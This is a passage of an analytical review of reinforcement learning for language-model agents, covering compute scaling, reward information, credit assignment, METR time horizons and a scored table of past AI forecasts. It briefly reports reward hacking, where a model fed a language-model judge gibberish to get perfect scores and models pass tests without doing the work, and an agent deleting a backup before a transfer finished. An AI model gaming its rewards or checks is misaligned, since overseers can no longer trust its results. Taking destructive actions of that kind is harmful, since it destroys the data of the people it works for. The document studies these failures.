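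The February 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes the dispute as unresolved. It suggests that RL mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The evidence since then fits that view but does not support the stronger hope that RL alone can take a model from no ability at a task to mastery.

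### How returns scale with computing power

Developers responded to the early results by spending much more on RL. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for RL on its o3 model as on o1, its predecessor, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. They set out to measure what such increases buy, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the success rate on new problems of the same kind followed an S-shaped curve:

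$$R_C = R_0 + (A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the computing used so far, and C_mid is the amount that produces half the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows the results for an invented model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B equal to 2.

| Computing, as a multiple of the midpoint | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
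|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | – |
| 1 | 40% | 12 points |
| 2 | 52% | 12 points |
| 4 | 58% | 6 points |
| 8 | 59% | 2 points |

When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, it closely matched the results up to 100,000. The estimated ceiling varied by only about 0.02 across three repeated runs. Three runs are a small sample, but the results were much more consistent than those from the simulated robots of 2017, where a new random seed could turn success into failure.

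The ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training method, so it is not a limit on RL in general. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it, while many other popular changes only made training reach about the same level faster. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing. This again suggests that the starting model matters as much as the RL.

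Khatri and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics, with some experiments on code, and the model wrote a single answer to each problem. They left tasks with many rounds of interaction for future work. Their curve is therefore good evidence that RL on language models has become more predictable, but not much evidence of how returns behave for an agent that works for hours.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from results that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He compared how much a model's score rose with more RL training and with more computing per answer. Developers typically needed 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. He argued that RL had produced impressive gains because it started from a very low base, but that increases in RL training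 on that scale would soon become impractical.

*How well does RL scale*, a version of the argument posted online, extends this to the jumps between generations of GPT models. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining. Other estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much computing per answer gives a similar gain. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as computing per answer does, the same gain would take about a million times as much RL. Ord calls this an educated guess, and each step in the reasoning adds uncertainty.

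Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The second point concerns levels already reached, while Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of going further, so both can be right. Khatri and colleagues' experiments partly support Ord, since they also found diminishing returns, and higher ceilings with longer answers. But they found that better methods and larger models can shift the curve too, and comparing a few published models cannot separate those effects from the effect of more RL.

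### How much one reward can teach

Ord has also suggested that returns are poor because a reward contains so little information. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit when both outcomes are equally likely and less otherwise. At a 2% success rate it carries about 0.14 bits on average, and at one in a million about 0.00002. In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns something from nearly every token it tries to predict. Ord estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move to RL had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

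The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. A 23,000-token answer provides at most one bit of feedback, and so does a software task that takes an agent 131,000 tokens. Karpathy made the same complaint in his interview with Patel, comparing RL to "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute and then receive a single number, which training applies to everything it did. LeCun had made a similar argument in 2016 with his cake analogy.

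One weakness of the argument is that it treats all bits as equally useful. A bit indicating whether a model's proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of an ordinary web page. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold even though the correctness checks on its 5.3 million answers supplied at most one bit each, or less than 0.7 megabytes in total. That is possible if RL mainly selects among behaviours that pretraining has already made available, since choosing one strategy out of a thousand takes only about ten bits.

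Even if RL provides little information, its returns need not fall. If RL were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, it would need more computing to reach any given level of performance, but each tenfold increase in computing could still bring the same gain. Returns would fall faster only if each bit of information took more computing to obtain as training went on. This does happen when answers grow longer, as they did for R1-Zero, and when developers move to longer tasks.

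The information argument is therefore strongest for the tasks where RL has been tried least. At 131,000 tokens per attempt, 5.3 million attempts would take about 700 billion tokens. Checking attempts can also take too long. Guo and colleagues did little large-scale RL on software engineering for this reason, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at such tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model. If a task takes a week to complete and check, each copy of the environment can produce at most 52 results a year.

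### Credit assignment in tasks with many turns

Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly trained language models as agents that browse websites, write and test software, or use other tools. In each turn, the agent writes text, takes an action and receives the result. Zhang reports that such tasks typically last 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, the average was about 64 turns.

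GRPO treats every token equally, which becomes a serious problem at this length. If an agent makes a fatal mistake in its third turn and then works sensibly for another 60, training discourages the good turns as much as the bad one. These errors in assigning credit average out over enough attempts, but longer tasks need more attempts.

The most direct way to measure an action's effect is to return to the moment before it and try something else. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if the experimenter restores the full state and treats both branches alike afterwards. But it can take many runs. If one action leads to success 50% of the time and another 60%, telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 200 runs of each. Doing this for every turn of a 64-turn task would take more than 25,000 runs to improve on one attempt.

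It also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Go-Explore needed this ability for its best results on Montezuma's Revenge. Software in a sealed test environment can often do this, but a live website cannot, and an email sent to a customer cannot be taken back.

Without restored states, more data may not help. Suppose an agent reloads a page after an error and the page works. The record looks the same whether reloading fixed the problem or the server had already recovered. Zhang proves that in such cases the record alone may not show whether an action helped or did harm, because the cause lies in something the agent never saw.

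Researchers have proposed many partial solutions, such as scoring each turn, estimating the chance of success from intermediate points, and having another model review the attempt afterwards. Zhang surveyed work from January 2024 to July 2026 and counted 56 methods designed mainly for credit assignment, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in detail, 32 dealt with intermediate steps that were hard to check and 19 with environments that were hard to replay. Zhang did not rank the methods because the experiments differed too much, and the survey may have missed some recent work. The existence of so many methods suggests that none has become standard.

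Theory gives some reason for optimism. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* cites a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from the final result is not fundamentally harder than learning from feedback at every step. The extra experience needed grows only as a power of the task's length, whereas the experience needed for blind exploration grows exponentially. Still, if the experience needed grew with the square of the length, a task ten times as long would need 100 times as much.

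### Where agents break as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined how already trained agents fail. It collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

They defined a task's length as the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so repeating a failed action 50 times does not make a short task long. Finding and buying a pair of headphones under $200, for instance, takes eight actions. They then lengthened tasks by inserting steps the agent could not skip, such as extra permission checks, and by joining several tasks together.

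Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer, but at different lengths for different types of work. A simulated robot might reliably move one block but fail completely at a three-step sequence, while web agents could handle a similar number of steps. A single figure for the longest task an agent can handle therefore leaves out large differences between types of work. METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people, have the same problem.

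On longer tasks, poor planning and forgetting became the main kinds of failure. One database agent deleted a backup before it had finished transferring the data, and other agents forgot a restriction given at the start. These mistakes differ from the random slips that the simple reliability formula assumes, because one bad plan or forgotten instruction can spoil every later step.

A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and the researchers compared its classifications with experts' on 40 attempts. Agreement was 0.84 between the model and the experts and 0.61 among the experts themselves, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the exact share of each category.

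Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not be enough and that agents need better planning and memory. Their experiment supports the claim about planning and memory better than the prediction about larger models, since it covered only a few models from a short period. It also cannot show how much of the problem comes from RL. For example, an agent may forget an instruction because of how its software stores earlier turns, and a better memory system might fix that without new training.

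### Tasks whose success is hard to check

All the methods above need a reward that distinguishes good work from bad. A computer can check a sum, but it has no comparable test for a business plan or a scientific judgment. Guo and colleagues wrote, without giving a date, that RL should eventually surpass people on any task with an effective check, however complex, but that tasks without one remained an open challenge.

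The obvious substitute is another model that acts as judge, but a model in training tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is called reward hacking. An early example was the robot arm that tipped over its block instead of lifting it. Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final RL round, because longer training with those rewards led the model to exploit the reward model.

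Karpathy gave Patel a more extreme example, in which a model trained against a language-model judge suddenly appeared to solve every mathematics problem. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into a meaningless string of letters, which the judge rated as perfect. Developers can add such cases to the judge's training data, but Karpathy expects the next judge to have other weaknesses. He roughly estimates that this kind of training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. DeepSeek's 400 steps suggest that his estimate is too low for some uses, though DeepSeek mixed its preference rewards with verifiable ones.

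Judges could also help with credit assignment by scoring partial work, which would give an agent more than one reward per task. Karpathy said that many laboratories were trying this but that it was hard to do well because the same weaknesses appear at every step.

Automatic checks have gaps too. A program can pass all its unit tests and still contain errors the tests don't cover, and a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Since RL rewards whatever passes, it can teach a model to exploit these gaps. This is harder to prevent on longer tasks, because there are more ways to pass a check without doing the work and more intermediate steps that nobody inspects. A project may also succeed or fail months after the agent has finished, too late to provide a reward for the training run.

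## How dated forecasts about learning agents came out, 2016 to 2026

Forecasts with a date and a checkable claim show how well people have judged the difficulties of RL. The largest set comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017), a survey of 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 on when AI would reach various milestones. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, made dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to score them every year, as he did in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020). Irpan (2020) gave probabilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

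From 2025, most forecasts were about agents built on language models. The table includes statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and by Karpathy. It also includes a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research, a forum post called *METR Time Horizons*, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

"Too early" means the forecaster expected the event sooner than it came, and "too late" means the opposite. For the 2016 survey, the due date is the median date, by which respondents as a group gave the milestone a 50% chance of having happened.

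| Forecast | Claim | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 2016 | Beat the best players on new levels of *Angry Birds* | mid-2019 | Not counted as done by January 2022 | Too early |
| Survey, 2016 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | early 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in July 2019 | About right |
| Survey, 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | early 2022 | No robot could | Too early |
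| Survey, 2016 | Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | mid-2022 | AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% in 2019 | Disputable |
| Survey, 2016 | Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | early 2023 | EfficientZero needed almost two hours in 2021 | Too early |
| Survey, 2016 | Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | late 2024 | No robot could | Too early |
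| Survey, 2016 | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | spring 2025 | Agent57 did in March 2020 | Too late by five years |
| Survey, 2016 | Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a higher score in November 2025 | Too late by 24 years |
| Brooks, 2018 | Technical press reports the limits of RL in games | by 2018 | It did | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | Laboratory demonstration of a conversational agent with long-term context | not before 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 | Disputable |
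| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis with free choice of stops in a major US city | not before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | Too late, unless remote help disqualifies it |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | – | Unresolved |
| Irpan, 2015 | AGI: 10% chance by 2045, 50% by 2050 | 2045, 2050 | – | Unresolved |
| Irpan, 2020 | AGI: 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 | 2035, 2045 | – | Unresolved |
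| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | end of 2025 | Mostly in programming | Too early for most work |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a test of fixing software bugs | August 2025 | About 75% | Too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Agents do four-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | end of 2025 | About four hours in early 2026 | Too early by a few months |
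| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee take about a decade | about 2035 | – | Unresolved |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Growth in time horizons slows | 2026 or 2027 | – | Unresolved |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Even odds on easily checked software tasks that take people years | end of 2026 | No suitable measurement | Unresolved |

### Games and robots in the 2016 survey

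A median is a weak prediction, because respondents thought the event was as likely to come after that date as before it. Seven of the survey milestones in the table had medians before 2026. Two were met on time, or three on a generous reading of AlphaStar's results. Seven tosses of a fair coin give two heads or fewer about 23% of the time, so this is little evidence that the respondents were too optimistic overall. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a later check. The 2016 answers implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, with a range of one to seven, and two were reached by then.

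Respondents expected an agent to beat novices at half of the Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and expected an agent to beat professional testers at all of the games about two years later. Agents reached the all-games milestone first because it set no limit on practice, so Agent57 could use 78 billion frames. Respondents also gave a median forecast of early 2034 for an agent to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as those players have.

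The median forecast for Atari depends heavily on how people's answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave spring 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* used the same answers but took the median of the curves' parameters, which gave late 2033. Both dates were too pessimistic, but the exact year deserves little weight because two reasonable methods differed by more than eight years.

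The survey's forecast for laundry-folding robots was too early. By late 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence had a robot that could fold laundry from a dryer, but more slowly than a person. A robot can practise folding for the equivalent of thousands of years only if its developers have a simulator that reproduces how cloth behaves. The survey's other robot milestone, a two-legged robot beating the fastest runners over five kilometres of city streets, had a median forecast of spring 2028, so it is not yet due.

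The largest error concerned the Putnam, a contest for university students, for which the median forecast was 2050. DeepSeek reported that a language model trained with RL to write and check proofs scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, above the best human score of 90. The company ran the test itself, on problems already published, and used far more computing per answer than an ordinary user would pay for. Even with those caveats, the forecast was far too late. Respondents answered before anyone had combined pretrained language models with verifiable rewards, and like Go programmers before AlphaGo, they judged by the systems they knew.

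### Forecasts of general AI, and Brooks's cautious dates

Irpan had written the best-known essay on what deep RL could not do, but he did not expect slow progress in AI overall. Between 2015 and 2020 he made his date for a 10% chance of AGI ten years earlier and his date for a 50% chance five years earlier, while leaving his 90% date at 2070. The main reasons he gave were better tools, more computing power and progress in unsupervised learning, which produced language models. In January 2024 he moved the 10% date earlier again, to 2028, and kept the 50% date at 2045.

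Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and they would be hard to score even when they come due, because forecasts of general AI depend so much on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The questions are nearly equivalent, but the median answer was 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

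Brooks wanted to slow down what he saw as irrational excitement. Most of his dates are "no earlier than" dates, which can be wrong only if something arrives sooner. In January 2020 he counted five correct predictions across AI, driving and spaceflight, and none that had been too pessimistic. His prediction about RL came true in 2018, when Irpan's essay and similar articles appeared, but it concerned what journalists would write and was already likely to come true by then.

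Later events challenged Brooks's forecasts more. ChatGPT appeared a month before the earliest date he had given for a laboratory demonstration of a convincing conversational agent. Its first version could process only a few thousand words at a time, so it arguably lacked the long-term context he required. In driving, Waymo's San Francisco service came eight years before his earliest date. In 2020 Brooks had refused to count Waymo's cars near Phoenix as truly driverless because people monitored every ride remotely, and he could raise a similar objection to cars that call for remote help. Driving is only weak evidence about RL, because RL may have played a small part in it.

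### How METR measures a time horizon

Games and contests have their own scores, but forecasts about agents at work need a measure of how difficult a job is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's answer, the 50% time horizon, which uses the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
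2. Pay professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, use estimates.
3. Give the model software that lets it use tools, and run it six times on each task.
4. Check suspicious runs for cheating, and fit a curve that predicts the success rate from the human time.

The curve has the form

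$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon does not measure how long an agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

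In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, records an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for the same model. These two values determine the curve, with β at about 0.8. The table compares the curve with the simple reliability formula, counting each minute of work as a step.

| Required success rate | Longest task on a curve like METR's | Longest task with a constant error rate |
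|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute | 2 minutes |

The bottom rows are extrapolations, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks. But the difference at 80% is real, and it arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can therefore use a 50% horizon to estimate roughly what share of such jobs the agent can do, but not to conclude that retrying a failed job will usually work.

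### Time horizons since 2023

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and published new values for older models. The table gives those values for the first four models and METR's later measurements for the last two.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
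| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Errors of this size are small compared with a rise from minutes to hours, but they can distort a trend based on a few recent models.

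Estimates of the horizon's doubling time have shortened. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months (210 days). Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With revised tasks, METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. Doubling times of 210, 135 and 89 days multiply the horizon by about 3, 6.5 and 17 a year, respectively. *METR Time Horizons* settled on a rate of tenfold a year.

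The latest values are the least certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point, and it had too few very long ones. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and a few results can move it by many hours. Adding harder tasks is slow because METR has to pay professionals to spend days on each one.

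Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the results cover much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

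Successive doublings of a time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have come from crossing this range. By the same analysis, the later rise from one hour to many hours is more impressive.

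None of these figures isolates the effect of RL. METR tests a whole system, and pretraining, RL, the surrounding software and the budget for each attempt all affect the result. Measuring RL's share would require testing the same pretrained model with different amounts of RL and everything else held constant. The evidence from timing is indirect and mixed. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing and developers can no longer increase it so quickly. But in early 2025 Greenblatt had seen good arguments that a large increase in RL would bring eight-hour horizons by August. In August the horizon was about two hours by METR's measure at the time, and he saw no very large jump. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

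### The "year of agents" and AI 2027

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the first agents may "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to prove wrong. Programmers did begin handing whole tasks to agents in 2025. Other work changed much less, and even at OpenAI in March 2026, agents working on their own completed only 13% of research tasks lasting four to eight hours.

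Karpathy responded to such claims in his October 2025 interview with Patel, saying it would be more accurate to speak of the decade of agents than the year of agents. His standard was an agent that a company could treat like an employee or an intern. He used agents daily but thought they could not yet meet this standard because they did not keep learning on the job, could not use a computer well enough and lacked several other abilities. He based his estimate of ten years on his sense, after some 15 years in the field, of how long such problems take. His standard was higher than Altman's, so both forecasts could turn out roughly right.

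*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-writers described month by month how AI might take over AI research and then improve itself rapidly in 2027. They presented this as one plausible path, and some of them expected slower progress. When the scenario came out, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, was about 64%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was about 75%, so it had risen by roughly half as much as predicted.

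The scenario's curve put 80% time horizons at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, one reader in the forum thread called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would manage eight times as much that year. No model did, but according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the scenario predicted.

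In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the events it described were on schedule. At that speed, something the scenario placed in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take about 37 months and happen in May 2028.

Opinions changed again after METR spent 11 weeks examining progress inside Anthropic. Its report of 5 November concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz judged this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He also wrote that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to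 1.3 times this year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all".

The report is weaker evidence than these reactions suggest. METR put the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The lower end would match the top of Greenblatt's estimate. METR said that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic removed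 most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

The central prediction of *AI 2027* is not yet due. Its numerical forecasts for software have so far been months too early, a small error compared with the 2016 survey's Atari forecast, which was off by five years.

### What agents complete in real work

Agents did much worse on tests of paid work than on METR's tasks. In October 2025, researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as design, architecture and video. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average, and the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. METR's original curve for GPT-5 implies a success rate of about 11% on a software task of that length, so length alone does not explain the result. Many of the projects required an agent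 to look at images or use unfamiliar design programs, and the whole product had to satisfy a client. The agents tested were 2025 models, however, and most of the growth in the table of horizons came later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on 18 November 2026, gives more recent figures about the company's own staff, including an estimate of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

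| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months. But OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If people learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those tasks, the success rate rises without any change in the model.

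The averages also combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing software for running finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* adds that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that people had to correct. But an agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be extremely useful to someone who checks its work. In an informal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

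Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that forecasters have greatly overestimated agents. He calculated that, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and by his calculation the *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high.

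A rough calculation supports part of his case. A METR-style curve fitted to OpenAI's two March figures gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes and an 80% rate on tasks of about 13 minutes. For October, the corresponding lengths are 2.2 hours and 16 minutes. By this estimate, the length of task that agents completed half the time more than doubled, but the length they completed 80% of the time hardly changed. The 80% values are extrapolated far beyond the data, so they could easily be wrong.

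Part of Naam's gap comes from a difference in definitions. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while OpenAI's staff know their own systems. METR thinks of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer. Naam reports an estimate that such a person could take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. If the full factor applied, the discrepancy at OpenAI would fall from 33 times to about 3. His comparison is strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as hours of an employee's time, but weaker evidence that the underlying progress is an illusion.

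### Tasks that are easy to check

In early 2026, Greenblatt offered an explanation for these conflicting results in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). He separated software tasks that are cheap and easy to check from all other tasks. For those that also require few new ideas, he estimated that the best public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had previously expected a factor of about 4, which he called a clear mistake.

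Greenblatt based this partly on his own trials. He gave agents two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the projects, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that required good ideas for improving something already well optimised, they made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. He did not name the tasks, so nobody else can check these estimates.

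When work is easy to check, developers have a reliable reward for RL training, and the agent can write its own tests as it works, run them and keep fixing what fails. A bad decision then wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Once an agent repairs nearly all its mistakes, each further doubling of the horizon can be easier than the one before.

Greenblatt thought the second benefit was larger. Performance dropped from tasks an agent can check itself to tasks only its developers can check, and dropped less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Where agents could not test their work, poor judgment held them back, and he thought judgment was improving much more slowly than general skill. METR's November results were consistent with this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical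 arguments.

Greenblatt almost doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. He reasoned that agents had advanced faster than he had expected and that even narrow software skills could speed up AI research. But he called his estimates unstable. He predicted that by the end of 2026, agents would succeed half the time on easily checked tasks that take people years to decades, but would reach 90% success only on those that take hours or days.

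His distinction also fits much of the earlier record. The forecasts that were far too pessimistic were about Atari and competition mathematics, where a program can practise almost without limit and gets a reliable score. The optimists were wrong about laundry and freelance design, which have neither advantage. *Angry Birds* is an exception, since it is easy to simulate and score. Small university teams worked on it in an annual competition, while the large laboratories spent their money on Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

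## What the record implies for forecasts of long-horizon competence

Most forecasts of when agents will manage long tasks extend a recent trend, usually METR's time horizons. People had similar hopes after TD-Gammon and the Atari programs, but the next tasks took years longer than expected. How much those disappointments should lower confidence in today's trend depends on how closely language-model agents resemble their predecessors and on what an agent must do to count as competent.

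### The argument from past stalls

Samuel's checkers program, TD-Gammon, and DeepMind's Atari and Go programs each raised hopes of a more general learning machine, and each time years passed without one appearing. Language-model agents are the latest success of this kind, so perhaps forecasters should expect another delay.

Brooks (1988) made a similar case about the whole field in *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine. He wrote that limited demonstrations kept raising expectations that later looked unjustified, as had happened with factory robots and with expert systems, which apply hand-written rules. He expected the same of neural networks, which were coming back into fashion. When he republished the column in 2025, he saw the pattern again in generative AI and humanoid robots. Muehlhauser had reviewed early AI forecasts partly to find out whether such a pattern should change today's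 expectations.

Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a few cases, puts a number on the argument. If something has happened s times out of n, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, three stalls in three cases give an estimated 4/5 chance that the next case will stall. This estimate is fragile because the rule starts by treating every possible stall rate as equally likely, and three cases don't narrow the range much. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 47% to 99%.

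What the record implies also depends heavily on which cases are chosen. One counterexample is OpenAI Five, which mastered a restricted version of Dota 2 three years after AlphaGo. Dota 2 involves more than a hundred times as many decisions per game as Go, yet OpenAI Five did not need the new methods its developers had thought necessary. Another is competition mathematics, where language models reached the top level decades before the median date in the 2016 survey.

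| Way of counting | Estimated chance of a stall |
|---|---|
| Three stalls in three celebrated results | 80% |
| The same, plus Dota 2 | 67% |
| The same, plus Dota 2 and competition mathematics | 57% |
| Three stalls in the 71 years since Samuel's program began to learn, for any two-year period | 8% |

The bottom row gives a rate per year instead of per result, because a forecast for the next two years needs a yearly rate. This rate is probably too low, since it includes years when the field had already stalled and so could not begin a new stall.

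A more basic problem is that people remember these three cases because they stalled. If RL had produced ten celebrated results and only three had stalled, someone who looked only at those three would still estimate an 80% chance of stalling, while someone who counted all ten would estimate 33%. On Go and Dota 2, experts made the opposite error and expected success later than it came.

In all three cases, progress continued on the original kind of task, but the skills did not spread to different tasks. Backgammon programs kept improving in the 1990s, and Atari scores rose quickly after DQN. The record is therefore good evidence against assuming that agents that write software well will soon run a business well, but much weaker evidence that their progress on software will stop.

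Lists of failed predictions can exaggerate too. In 1988 Brooks wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete within a year. In 2025 he went back to the paper, by Bernard Widrow, found that it proposed a computer that people would teach instead of program, and admitted that he had overstated the claim. He now thinks Widrow was "directionally right", as was a 1949 author who expected machines to work as stenographers and translators, though neither could have known when it would happen.

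### Why language models might be different

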